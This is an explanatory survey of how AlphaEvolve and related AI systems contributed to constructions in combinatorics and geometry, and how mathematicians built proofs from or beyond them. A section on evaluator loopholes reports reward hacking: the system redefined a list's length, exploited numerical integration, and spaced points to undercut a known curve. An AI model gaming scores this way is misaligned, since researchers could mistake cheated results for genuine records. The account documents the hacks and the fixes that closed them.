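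In the plane, AlphaEvolve found the known optimal construction, which is based on squares. In three dimensions it found several new ones. One of them, for primes *p* that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, uses the points for which *y* + *x*² + *g* + *z* and *y* + *x*² + *g* − *z* are both squares, where *g* is the constant (*p* − 1)/4. About a quarter of all points meet both conditions. They include a line in every direction that is not parallel to the plane *x* = 0, and adding a copy of the two-dimensional set inside that plane supplies the remaining directions. The exact size of the construction is *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8, which is 53 out of 125 points when *p* = 5. Bukh and Chao had already published a construction with the same first two terms and an error of order *p*, so the improvement is very slight.

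AlphaEvolve provides only code and a list of the construction's sizes for the primes it has tried. When a construction looked good for many primes, the team asked Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, for a formula for the size and a proof. They then compared the formula with the recorded sizes. Agreement made the proof more credible but did not show that it was correct, so in one three-dimensional case they also used AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. AlphaProof was able to turn Deep Think's prose into a complete formal proof because the argument, though long, was an elementary count that used only facts already in Lean's library.

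In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof linked the size of the set to elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. The number of points on such a curve varies irregularly with *p*, so the size has no simple formula, only an estimate with an error of order *p*^(3/2). The team therefore had no exact formula to compare with their data. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

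They also thought at first that the four-dimensional construction was a more noticeable improvement, but then found that Bukh and Chao had already published nearly the same one. After a change of variables, the two constructions are identical outside a three-dimensional part of the space. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, and Tao says it is unclear whether the system had absorbed it in training, picked up related ideas or found the construction independently. AlphaEvolve's version comes with a more precise estimate of the size.

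### Tao's route to better Nikodym sets

In a Nikodym set, every point of the space, in the set or not, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Mathematicians expect these sets to fill nearly the whole space, so they ask how many points they can remove from the space and still have a Nikodym set. Here the field can have *q* elements for any prime power *q*, such as 7 or 9, but its arithmetic is modulo *q* only when *q* is prime. Little was known about three or more dimensions unless *q* was a perfect square or a power of a small prime.

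*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) records who or what contributed each step. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions deletes eight surfaces of the form *z* = *xⁱy*, where *i* runs from −4 to 4, excluding 0. Each surface has about *q*² points, and the numerical results suggested that about 8*q*² points could be deleted. Deep Think had trouble analysing the surfaces because they were complicated. Deep Think replaced the 4 with an adjustable number and argued that one could delete about 2*q*² log *q* points, where log is the natural logarithm, but its output acknowledged that the argument was only heuristic.

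When people read the argument, they realised that they could delete the same number of points at random and prove that this works. If one deletes each point of the space with a probability slightly below 2 log *q*/*q*, the *q* − 1 other points on a line through a given point all survive with a probability slightly above 1/*q*². About *q*² lines pass through each point, so every point very probably keeps at least one intact line. Random deletion therefore did better than AlphaEvolve's surfaces. Tao's blog post says that, in retrospect, it was an obvious thing to try.

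The surfaces still suggested a useful idea. A line meets a surface of degree *D* where a certain polynomial of degree *D* is zero. The chance that a typical line misses the surface is about the chance that a random shuffle of *D* objects moves every one of them. That chance is 1/2 for *D* = 2 and 1/3 for *D* = 3, and it tends to 1/*e*, about 0.37, as *D* grows. Deep Think had used 1/*e*. People reading its analysis saw that they should use only quadratic surfaces (*D* = 2), which have about as many points as the others but miss more lines. By this reasoning, one could delete about 2.89 log *q* quadratic surfaces before some points have no suitable lines left, 44% more than random deletion allows.

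A quadratic equation usually has two solutions or none, so if a point lies on a deleted surface, almost every line through it meets that surface a second time. Deep Think found this flaw when the team asked it to reproduce the argument, and it suggested that the method could not go beyond two surfaces.

Tao got around the difficulty with changes that, he writes, did not come from any AI tool. He put back a small random fraction of the deleted points, so that some of the second intersections disappeared. He also let a few points fail completely and repaired each by adding a line. But the standard estimates for counting points on surfaces were not accurate enough when only a few lines through each point survived, so he stopped earlier, at about 1.44 log *q* surfaces in three dimensions. At that stage a typical point still had more than *q* usable lines, and he could delete about *q*² log *q*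 more points at random, for a total of about 2.44*q*² log *q* deleted points. Will Sawin simplified the last step of the proof, and Tao left the better constant, 2.89, as a conjecture.

The theorem uses none of the machine's constructions, and people wrote the whole proof. Tao still considers the computer experiments instrumental in finding it. That seems fair, since the idea of deleting surfaces came from AlphaEvolve and the comparison of degrees came from reading Deep Think's rough analysis.

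### Parabolas and square differences

In two dimensions, when *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew of Nikodym sets that omit about *q*^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve only found sets that omit on the order of *q* log *q* points. The team reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that omit a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

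One of its constructions deletes parabolas *y* = *x*² + *s* for about √*q* values of *s*. Following the tangent from a point on such a parabola, so that *x* changes by *t*, changes *y* − *x*² from *s* to *s* − *t*². The tangent can therefore meet another deleted parabola only if two of the chosen values of *s* differ by a square. For suitable *q* there are √*q* values with no such pair, so the tangent at each deleted point meets no other deleted point. Putting back a few random points takes care of the points that were not deleted. After Tao worked this out, Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it is a special case of a known construction.

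For prime *q* this recipe gives much less, because the known sets with no square differences modulo *q* are tiny. In January 2026, Hunter, Pohoata and colleagues got around this in *Large point-line matchings and small Nikodym sets*. They started from an older construction by Tamás Szőnyi, and they cite the AlphaEvolve collaboration for drawing attention to the Nikodym problem. They used ordinary whole numbers, where sets without square differences can be much larger, with about *N*^0.733 elements between 1 and *N*. If the coordinates are small enough, reducing them modulo *q* creates no new coincidences, and the same algebra with parabolas gives about *q*^1.233 points in the plane, each with a line through it that avoids all the other points.

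Deleting these points does not give a Nikodym set, because the remaining points also need lines. Adding a dimension and deleting every point directly above or below a deleted point of the plane solves this, because each remaining point then has a vertical line and each deleted point can use a copy of its line in the plane. In three dimensions this removes about *q*^2.233 points. For large *q* that is far more than any constant times *q*² log *q*, so it improves on both Tao's theorem and, for prime *q*, the constant he had conjectured.

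Six months later, in *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, Pohoata (2026) replaced the whole numbers with larger number systems in which each number has several real versions. He used numbers whose versions add up to zero. The difference of two such numbers has the same property, but the versions of a nonzero square are all positive, so the difference is never a nonzero square. For a positive proportion of primes, this gives nearly *q*^(3/2) points in the plane, which is close to the known maximum. This result disproves a conjecture that he and his colleagues had made in January.

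### A function with 50,000 steps

Other results in the 67-problem study gave people much less to work with. One problem is to find how flat the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be when both are drawn independently from the same distribution. The score is the average height of the graph of the sum's distribution, weighted by how likely each sum is, divided by the height of its peak. A perfectly flat graph would score 1. If both numbers are uniform on an interval, the graph is a triangle, which scores 2/3. In 2009 Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa reached 0.889 with a distribution of 20 steps and tentatively conjectured that scores could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

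In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve reached a score of 0.8962 with a 50-step function. Christopher Boyer and Zane Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly move in the direction that improves the score fastest. Georgiev and colleagues resumed the AlphaEvolve run, and after a few hours AlphaEvolve was also using gradient-based methods. It finished at 0.961 with a 50,000-step function. They call this function "highly irregular and difficult to plot" and offer no rule that describes it. The function proves that 0.961 is achievable, but it doesn't indicate whether the limit is 0.97 or 1.

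More searching did not help with that, although by November 2026 other automated searches had raised the record to 0.9637. On the related problem of how low the peak can be, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports another small improvement on AlphaEvolve's result, using a function with 30,000 steps.

*Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić, 2026) uses a different kind of construction to prove that the score can get arbitrarily close to 1. The construction produces a huge number of separate plateaus instead of one flat block. The plateaus are all nearly as high as the peak, and together they carry almost all of the probability. The pieces of the original distribution are uneven, but their coefficients come from an expression whose square has all coefficients equal to 1, so their combinations are level. The paper's estimates guarantee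 a score of 0.99 for an example with more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps, too many for any numerical search to write down.

AI also played a large part here, but in a different role. ChatGPT found the proof in a series of largely autonomous chats between June and November 2026, with access to the mathematicians' sketches of a related construction. The mathematicians then simplified the proof and wrote it up. The 50,000-step function was an improvement when it was found, but the explanation does not visibly use it.

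### Quick tests, many fields and better intuition

Tao describes the main use of AlphaEvolve as fast experimentation. In a statement for *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system's achievements, he says that mathematicians can now quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples or confirm their beliefs about which objects are best. He says this improves their intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find.

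Although the setting is promotional, the 67-problem study contains examples of AlphaEvolve's constructions leading to human proofs. One problem concerned the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which leads to a question about the entropy of pairs of random whole numbers. AlphaEvolve proposed discrete versions of the bell curve, which slightly improved the known bounds but were not exactly optimal. They led Tao to prove results about how the best values behave in a limiting case.

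When tested on famous conjectures, AlphaEvolve usually found the objects that mathematicians already believed to be optimal, and it never found a counterexample. Tao suggests in his blog post that the conjectures may be true, or that the system may only have tried obvious constructions that earlier researchers had tried privately. He thinks such failed searches are worth recording systematically, since at present they are passed on informally, if at all. He also expects mathematicians to run such a search routinely before publishing a new conjecture, as a check that falls far short of proof.

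Gómez-Serrano sees the gain mostly in speed and breadth. Once the team had a prompt and an evaluator for one problem, they could often adapt both to similar problems. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current AI models are good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", tedious work that people do not want to do. He added that their successes are scattered among many unreported failures.

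Getting a mathematical idea from a high-scoring solution is harder. In an interview with the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, a research centre near Barcelona, Gómez-Serrano asked how people can translate the structure in a machine's solution into mathematical intuition, and said, "That's something we still don't fully grasp."

In October 2025, Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians had AlphaEvolve look for complicated regions in the network formed by all orderings of *n* cards. It returned about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that when *n* is a power of 2, the program shrinks to about five lines, which the group could analyse completely. Quanta Magazine reports that the regions contain enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube. The group had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes, and Williamson says the structure had been in front of mathematicians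 for 50 years.

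## How people overtook AlphaEvolve on sums and differences of sets

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, along with several mathematical records. Within eight days, Robert Gerbicz of Halásztelek, Hungary, had beaten one of them by changing one detail of a 2007 construction. AlphaEvolve had found a long list of integers by unconstrained search, while Gerbicz used a rule that produces sets of any size.

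### More differences than sums

For two sets *A* and *B* of integers, *A* + *B* is the set of all sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B*, and *A* − *B* is the set of all differences. In *Sums and differences of finite sets*, Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa (2007) asked how large *A* − *B* can be when *A* + *B* is at most a constant times as large as *A*. The problem is to find the largest exponent θ for which |*A* − *B*| can be about |*A* + *B*|^θ in arbitrarily large examples, where |*X*| is the number of members of *X*. Ignoring constant factors, a million sums would allow about ten million differences if θ were 1.17, and a hundred million if θ were 4/3, the best known upper bound.

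A single finite set is enough to prove a lower bound. If *U* is a finite set of non-negative integers that contains 0, then θ is at least

1 + log(|*U* − *U*| / |*U* + *U*|) / log(2 max *U* + 1),

where max *U* is the largest member. The condition |*U* − *U*| ≤ 2 max *U* + 1 always holds, because every difference is one of the 2 max *U* + 1 integers from −max *U* to max *U*.

The set *U* = {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (the integers from −3 to 3), which gives a bound of 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. There are more differences than sums because 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are the same number, while 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 are not. A better bound requires a set that has many more differences than sums but whose largest member is still fairly small.

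The 2007 construction starts with all vectors of *m* non-negative integers whose sum is at most *L*. It turns each vector into a number by multiplying each entry by a weight for its position and adding the results, as decimal notation does with digits. For *m* = 2 and *L* = 1, the vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights 1 and 3 they become 0, 1 and 3, the set above. The weights grow fast enough that different vector sums give different numbers, as do different vector differences, so one can count the sums and differences of the vectors instead of the numbers. A set of roughly 30,000 numbers built this way gave θ ≥ 1.14465. That record stood until AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584.

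### Gerbicz's cap on the digits

In *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, Gerbicz (2025) noticed that the old weights leave room for an entry as large as *L* in every position, although the entries add up to at most *L*, so the average entry is at most *L*/*m*. He therefore allowed only vectors whose entries are at most a small number *B*. Sums of two entries then range from 0 to 2*B*, and differences from −*B* to *B*. Both ranges contain 2*B* + 1 values, so the weights can be the powers of 2*B* + 1.

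In his record example, *m* is 81,411 and *L* is 65,536, so the average entry is less than 1. The 2007 weights would grow by a factor of about 131,000 from each position to the next, compared with a factor of 11 when *B* = 5. The cap excludes some vectors but makes the largest number in the set far smaller.

The rule gives a good bound only when the parameters are well chosen. For *m* = 4, *L* = 8 and *B* = 3, it produces 221 numbers with 2,075 sums and 2,307 differences, which gives a bound of 1.0136, worse than {0, 1, 3}. Gerbicz first fixed *L* = 64 and tried all values of *m* up to 128 and of *B* up to 7. This search took less than a second on one processor core and reached 1.162997, which beat AlphaEvolve. He also saw that the best results tended to have *B* = 5 and *m* close to 5*L*/4, so he searched near those values when *L* was a thousand times larger. The final set gives 1.173050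 and has more than 10^43,546 members.

No computer could store such a set, but the bound depends only on the number of sums, the number of differences, and the largest member. Gerbicz could calculate all three from the rule. A vector is a sum of two permitted vectors exactly when its entries are at most 2*B* and add up to at most 2*L*, and a standard formula gives the number of such vectors. For {0, 1, 3}, these are the six two-entry vectors with total at most 2. To count the differences, one chooses which positions are positive, then separately counts the ways to fill those positions and the rest. The exact calculation for the record set took about 15 hours.

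### The limit of the family and the present record

Gerbicz predicted that larger values of *L* would probably add less than 0.0001. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, let the number of positions go to infinity, with *L* growing in proportion. The numbers of sums and differences then grow exponentially, at rates that follow from large deviation theory, which describes how unlikely the average of many random quantities is to be far from its expected value. Zheng could therefore replace the counts with a formula in a few variables and maximise it numerically. The best value is 1.173077, at *B* = 5, compared with 1.17214 at *B* = 4 and 1.17286 at *B* = 6.

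Zheng improved the record by only 0.000027, but his calculation also indicates that Gerbicz's family can yield almost no further improvement. A list of 54,265 integers doesn't show how much improvement remains, so someone who wants to improve it can only keep searching.

As of June 2026, *A curated collection of optimization constants*, maintained by Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao, listed a highest lower bound of 1.1740744, credited to S. Griego in May. Its entries are reviewed for plausibility but not certified. This value is above Zheng's limit, so Griego presumably changed the construction instead of just enlarging it. According to the collection's page on *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, no choice of *U* can give more than 1.25 through the formula, so reaching 4/3 would require a different method.

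AlphaEvolve improved the 2007 record by about 0.0138, and Gerbicz added another 0.0147. He did not use AlphaEvolve's set, but its result gave him evidence that the old record was weak and brought publicity to the problem. Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve project, welcomed Gerbicz's paper on Mastodon and warned against a "zero-sum narrative" of winners and losers. In his view, such tools can find the weak records, and experts can then concentrate on those.

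### An AI agent finds a family for the reverse problem

Machines can also find families of sets that people can describe. A related problem is to find a single set *A* with many sums and few differences, as measured by the ratios |*A* + *A*|/|*A*| and |*A* − *A*|/|*A*|. The first ratio is never more than the square of the second, and nobody knew whether the exponent 2 could be lowered. AlphaEvolve found a set with exponent 1.1219. This looked like an improvement on the 1973 record of 1.0598 that the team used for comparison, but David Penman and Matthew Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013.

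In *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, Lin and Li (2026) began with the same kind of search, using Tencent's AI research agent Hyra, and raised the exponent from about 1.14 to 1.21. Their evaluator worked from a complete list of the set's members, so memory limited the size of the sets it could score. They then let the agents propose constructions in words, with supporting arguments, and had another LLM judge the proposals. After about 24 hours they had a family of constructions whose exponents tend to 2, which settles the question. Lin and Li checked and corrected the argument themselves, and there is also a formal proof in Lean.

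The family again depends on digits. Numbers are written in base 12 using only the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. Sums of two of these digits leave every remainder on division by 12, while differences leave every remainder except 6. With more digits, the sums still cover everything, but the differences cover a shrinking share, because the number of differences grows by a factor of about 11.62 per digit instead of 12. Lin and Li combine these numbers with a second set, chosen so that the sums fill all of *s*² classes while the differences fill only about 2*s* of them. The other classes stay almost empty because no difference of two digits leaves remainder 6. As *s* grows, the first ratio therefore becomes roughly the square of the second.

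The best exponent they report from any search before the theorem is 1.2851. The first set in the family that is guaranteed to do better has about 10¹⁹⁰ elements.

### Boyer and Li's function

The autoconvolution problem is to determine how flat the distribution of a sum of two random numbers can be. It went through a long series of numerical records before anyone found the right family of functions. Boyer and Li (2025), in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality*, beat AlphaEvolve's first score a month after its announcement. Boyer and Li, who met through a call for undergraduate research projects, had found their function in November 2024, before they knew of AlphaEvolve's.

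Their method was fairly standard. They started with a random function of 23 steps, tried many random changes, kept the best result and gradually made the changes smaller. They then split every step into five and improved the resulting 115 heights with a gradient-based method. Splitting and improving once more gave a function of 575 steps.

They also compared the shapes of the resulting distributions of the sum, on a scale where 1 means the same shape. Their distribution scored 0.996 against the one from Matolcsi and Vinuesa's 2009 function, although they had not used that function in their search. It scored only 0.848 against AlphaEvolve's. Good results evidently did not require one particular shape, which made it hard to guess a general rule from any of these functions.

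People used AlphaEvolve's later function with 50,000 steps, but only as a numerical starting point. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reached 0.9512 with its own evolved program. When its developers edited the program by hand and started it from AlphaEvolve's function, it reached 0.9626, above AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

The family that settled the problem partly resembles Gerbicz's. Crmarić and colleagues place the pieces of their function according to digits in a large base, so that different combinations of pieces never overlap. One integer *m* determines the function, and the score is at least about 1 − 1/*m*. At *m* = 30, this lower bound exceeds every numerical record up to November 2026.

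### From 593 spheres to 604

Mathematicians have not drawn a comparable idea from AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Georgiev and colleagues describe no pattern in the arrangement, and the best upper bound they list for the number of touching spheres is 868.

AI agents soon found much larger arrangements on EinsteinArena, a platform where they submit solutions to open problems and can see each other's work. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), the organisers first asked for 594 spheres and later for 604, scoring attempts with the overlap penalty that AlphaEvolve's developers had suggested. The agents reached 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that another multi-agent system, the Station, then produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres along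 with theorems about their structure.

The scoring method clearly helped others, but there is less reason to think the 593 spheres themselves did. The jump of 11 also suggests that AlphaEvolve's arrangement was far from the best possible, so its structure, if it has any, may not be worth much study.

### Had anyone tried hard before?

One objection is that AlphaEvolve set these records because few people had put much computing effort into the problems. This is largely right for autoconvolution. The 20-step function from 2009 remained the best published for almost 16 years. Boyer and Li then beat AlphaEvolve's first result with ordinary optimisation, without an LLM.

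Other comparisons also support the sceptic. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) supports the claim in its title with results on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, including sums and differences. On another of the nine, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that simply taking the best of 25,600 LLM samples gave a better bound.

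On the related problem of how low the peak of a sum's distribution can be, however, Damek Davis tried a wide range of optimisation methods and could not beat AlphaEvolve. The kissing problem was also not neglected, since it dates from 1694 and specialists had improved the bounds in several dimensions shortly before AlphaEvolve did.

The 18-year gap between results on sums and differences lasted because nobody had looked closely at the old construction, not because computers were too slow. Once Gerbicz thought of capping the entries, he passed AlphaEvolve with a calculation that took less than a second, and a computer from 2007 could have done it. More computing has produced better numbers, as the autoconvolution records show, but settling that problem and the reverse one took a family of constructions that people could describe. The gap between 1.174 and 4/3 in the original problem remains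 open.

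## Eleven mathematicians using AlphaEvolve for three months

Two of the four mathematicians in the 67-problem study worked at Google DeepMind and already knew AlphaEvolve well. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 mathematicians from outside the company used the system over three months. They were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some were proficient in Python, and others rarely wrote code. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 200 each.

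Each participant began with a 45-minute session to set up a first question and then had unrestricted access to AlphaEvolve. They shared a chat channel with the tool's designers and with mathematicians from its development team. After three to four weeks, the researchers interviewed participants for up to an hour. Two researchers separately marked recurring themes in the interview transcripts and chat logs, then compared their notes and resolved any differences. They used the records of all the experiments to put the themes in context.

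The study is better evidence of how mathematicians use such a tool than of how much it helps them. The people who built the interface also ran the interviews and picked the quotations. The study had only 11 participants and no comparison group using other software. Participants could ask the developers for help and faced no strict limit on computing, which is unusual in academic mathematics. They did get results, including the hypercubes that Ellenberg, Williamson and their colleagues found.

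### From a rough prompt to a run of several days

An AlphaEvolve experiment needs a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. Participants typed a description, and an LLM assistant drafted all three, along with code to draw pictures of the results. Many typed very little. One deliberately didn't think for long about the description because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's draft.

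Next, the user ran the starting program and the evaluator without any evolution, and looked at the score and the picture. This test caught many ordinary mistakes before a full run, which makes thousands of LLM calls and can last for days. The user then ran short trials of the real search. One participant, working on a matrix connectivity problem, refined the set-up over a series of short experiments before starting runs of several days. They also ran other series in parallel on different problems.

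Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, or finding out what to ask by running experiments. They contrast it with using a coding assistant, where users mostly know what they want and only have to communicate it. A mathematician may want the best arrangement of some objects but not know which score will lead a search towards it or which conditions to spell out. Sensemaking, an older term, means working out what the results mean. Participants alternated between the two because each result changed the next experiment.

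Intentmaking is a new word for something experimental scientists have always done. The researchers compare it to calibrating a laboratory instrument, and the comparison is useful because participants were learning about their mathematical problem and about AlphaEvolve at the same time. A disappointing run could be due to either.

The repetition soon left participants with dozens of nearly identical experiments, which they found hard to tell apart. The assistant also sometimes broke the rest of the evaluator when they asked it to change one function.

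### Partial credit for hyperplanes

In one chat exchange, a participant who wanted to slice edges with as few hyperplanes as possible designed a score with the developers. A hyperplane is the counterpart of a plane in a space of any dimension. The study does not name the exact problem, but it resembles one about how many hyperplanes it takes to slice every edge of a hypercube, which *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025) describes.

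In three dimensions the hypercube is an ordinary cube, whose corners are the points with all coordinates equal to 1 or −1. A plane slices an edge if the edge's two ends lie on opposite sides of the plane. The planes *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0 slice four edges each and together slice all 12. In the same way, *n* hyperplanes are always enough to slice every edge in *n* dimensions.

Two planes can slice at most ten of the cube's twelve edges. A plane slices at most two edges of each of the six faces, and every edge belongs to two faces, so one plane can slice up to six edges. The planes *x* + *y* + *z* = 0 and *x* + *y* − *z* = 0 each slice six edges, but two of those edges are the same, so together they slice ten.

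One developer thought the participant's search was failing because the reward was too sparse. AlphaEvolve easily found solutions with *n* hyperplanes, or *n* − 1 with a hint, but after that the score didn't show whether a new attempt was getting closer. On the cube, a score that counts only complete solutions gives every pair of planes the same failing result, whether the pair slices four edges or ten.

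The participant asked for partial scores and suggested rewarding solutions that slice most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The developer's answer was a high penalty for missed edges. Suppose the score is the number of planes plus a penalty for each missed edge, and lower is better. With a penalty of 1 on the cube, using no planes scores 12, the best single plane scores 7, the best pair scores 4, and three planes that slice every edge score 3. The search can therefore improve its score one plane at a time until it reaches the complete solution. With a penalty of 0.1, the best possible score is 1.2, which comes from using no planes.

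The study does not report how this experiment ended, but a search that rewards partial solutions has worked on the hypercube problem. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (2026) describes an algorithm, developed with a different LLM-driven system, that looks for collections of hyperplanes that slice many edges and improves them through small changes. The algorithm found eight hyperplanes that slice all 5,120 edges of the 10-dimensional hypercube, where the best earlier construction needed nine.

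### Score curves, pictures and simpler solutions

A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so participants seldom judged progress by reading them. They checked several times on the first day that the experiment was still working, then daily or every few days. Scores usually improve quickly at first and then level off, and participants wanted to know whether the later gains came from a better strategy or from chance and rounding. Many also knew what value they were hoping for. One could see the score approaching −0.5, the interesting region, but did not expect it to get there.

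Apart from the score curve, the mathematicians relied mostly on the constructions and pictures of them. The interface's short AI-written summaries of the programs were vague, but they helped participants decide which programs to open. Reading the code can be useful when a program builds the object directly, as with FunSearch's cap sets and the hypercubes.

One participant let an experiment continue after it had found good solutions, to see "whether simpler ones might emerge". They may not, because an ordinary score does not reward simplicity. Another participant could not tell whether a solution was a lucky configuration or a new strategy. If one line of related programs kept producing good solutions, that suggested an idea that might apply to other problems.

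Bäuerle and colleagues argue that this way of working helps mathematicians gain understanding from a computer search. They have less evidence for this than for their account of the mathematicians' working habits. They quote participants who wanted to understand an idea, but they do not follow any such idea through to a theorem.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python lets a program define its own kind of list and how its length is calculated, so a list of three numbers can return a length of a million. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but if the task is to find a large set and the evaluator measures the length of the returned list, this trick earns a high score anyway. AlphaEvolve can find such tricks because its LLM writes arbitrary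 code, while a search that only adds and removes edges in a graph could not.

Other loopholes are mathematical. In the first problem of the 67-problem study, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. Such an estimate samples the function at a limited number of points and can miss what happens between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. The team would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which are much easier to integrate reliably.

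They ran into a subtler loophole in a problem about large graphs. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs, each of which gives a point on or above the curve. The team joined neighbouring points with straight lines and asked for the smallest area underneath. AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through values that no graph attains. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

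To repair the score, the team had to work out what one graph implies about graphs with other edge densities. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding a small share of edges increases the share of triangles by at most three times as much. So they drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and measured the area below all of these lines. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. The team had noticed the flaw because they knew the answer, but on an open problem they could have mistaken the flawed result for a new record.

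The interface in the 11-mathematician study includes a critique agent, an LLM that uses a list of known reward hacks to examine each experiment during the test stage. It was good at spotting common patterns, and participants found it helpful, but new hacks still appeared during the runs. Participants still had to find many loopholes by running a trial, checking the results and restarting with a stricter evaluator. One participant said experiments that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well their support tools work.

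To close a loophole, the user has to state a condition that had seemed too obvious to write down. The team learned only about Python from the redefined list, but the triangle problem exposed an assumption in their question, that every value between two achievable values is also achievable. One participant described the whole process as discovering "how you actually specify the objective".

An unexpected score can also expose a mistake in the mathematician's own analysis. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make it true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that rule out all other pairs, and it ruled out slightly fewer than they expected. When they looked at its polynomials, they realised they had neglected the condition on the roots. One of their supposed extreme cases required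 real roots of the same absolute value, and an odd number of such roots cannot add up to zero unless they are all zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved.

### Bérczi's local corrections

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes one participant's work in detail. The participant, a geometer, chose three combinatorial problems outside his field, including one about graphs and one about Latin squares. For each problem he ran about ten experiments, lasting from a few hours to two days, and improved the test cases and the score between runs. His guiding idea was that a program might solve a large problem by repeating small corrections.

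The graph problem is the reconstruction conjecture. A graph with *n* vertices has *n* cards, each an unlabeled copy of the graph with a different vertex and its edges removed. The conjecture is that the cards determine the graph whenever *n* is at least 3. Bérczi asked AlphaEvolve for a program that rebuilds graphs from their cards. He shuffled the vertices on each card separately, because a consistent order would have revealed the answer. The score depended mainly on how many cards matched, with partial credit for details such as the right number of edges. An early evaluator compared cards by a quick fingerprint, which different graphs can share, so he switched to an exact comparison.

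AlphaEvolve took about an hour to find a program that succeeded on all 896 test cases for one class of planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Every edge is missing from two cards, so the program can calculate the total number of edges and then the number at each removed vertex. It picks the card for a vertex with the fewest edges, which is at most five in a planar graph. It then tries the possible ways of putting that vertex back until all the cards match.

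Bérczi conjectured that the cards determine every graph in this class, but the perfect score is weak evidence for this. The original graph is always among the candidates, so the program is bound to find some graph with the right cards. The score does not measure whether a different graph could have the same cards, and ruling that out is the hard part of the conjecture.

A Latin square is an *n* × *n* grid in which each of *n* symbols appears once in every row and every column. Each row or column is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to put its symbols in order. The square is odd if an odd number of its rows and columns are odd, and even otherwise. According to the Alon–Tarsi conjecture, when *n* is even, there are never equally many even and odd squares. One approach is to find a rule that pairs even squares with odd ones, and then study the squares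 left over. Bérczi had AlphaEvolve search for such a rule.

The rules it found use a simple trade. Suppose two rows are 1 2 3 4 5 6 and 2 3 1 5 6 4. Both have the symbols 1, 2 and 3 in the first three columns, so exchanging the rows in only those columns gives 2 3 1 4 5 6 and 1 2 3 5 6 4 and leaves the grid a Latin square. The three columns form a cycle because the 1 in the upper row of the first column is in the lower row of the third, the 3 in the upper row of the third is in the lower row of the second, and the 2 in the upper row of the second is in the lower row of the first. Bérczi proved that a trade along one cycle switches the square between even and odd exactly when the cycle's length is odd. Each column in the cycle changes type, while any changes to the two rows cancel.

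The rule also has to choose its trades so that applying it twice restores the original square, since otherwise the squares do not form pairs. Bérczi made this a strict requirement. In a second experiment he gave programs extra credit for changing few cells, because he wanted a rule simple enough to analyse. In a third he shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of each square before the test, so that a program could not rely on fixed positions. Applying the final rule twice restored every test square. The rule switched 98% of the test squares with *n* = 8 between even and odd, and all of those with *n* = 10, 12, 14 and 26.

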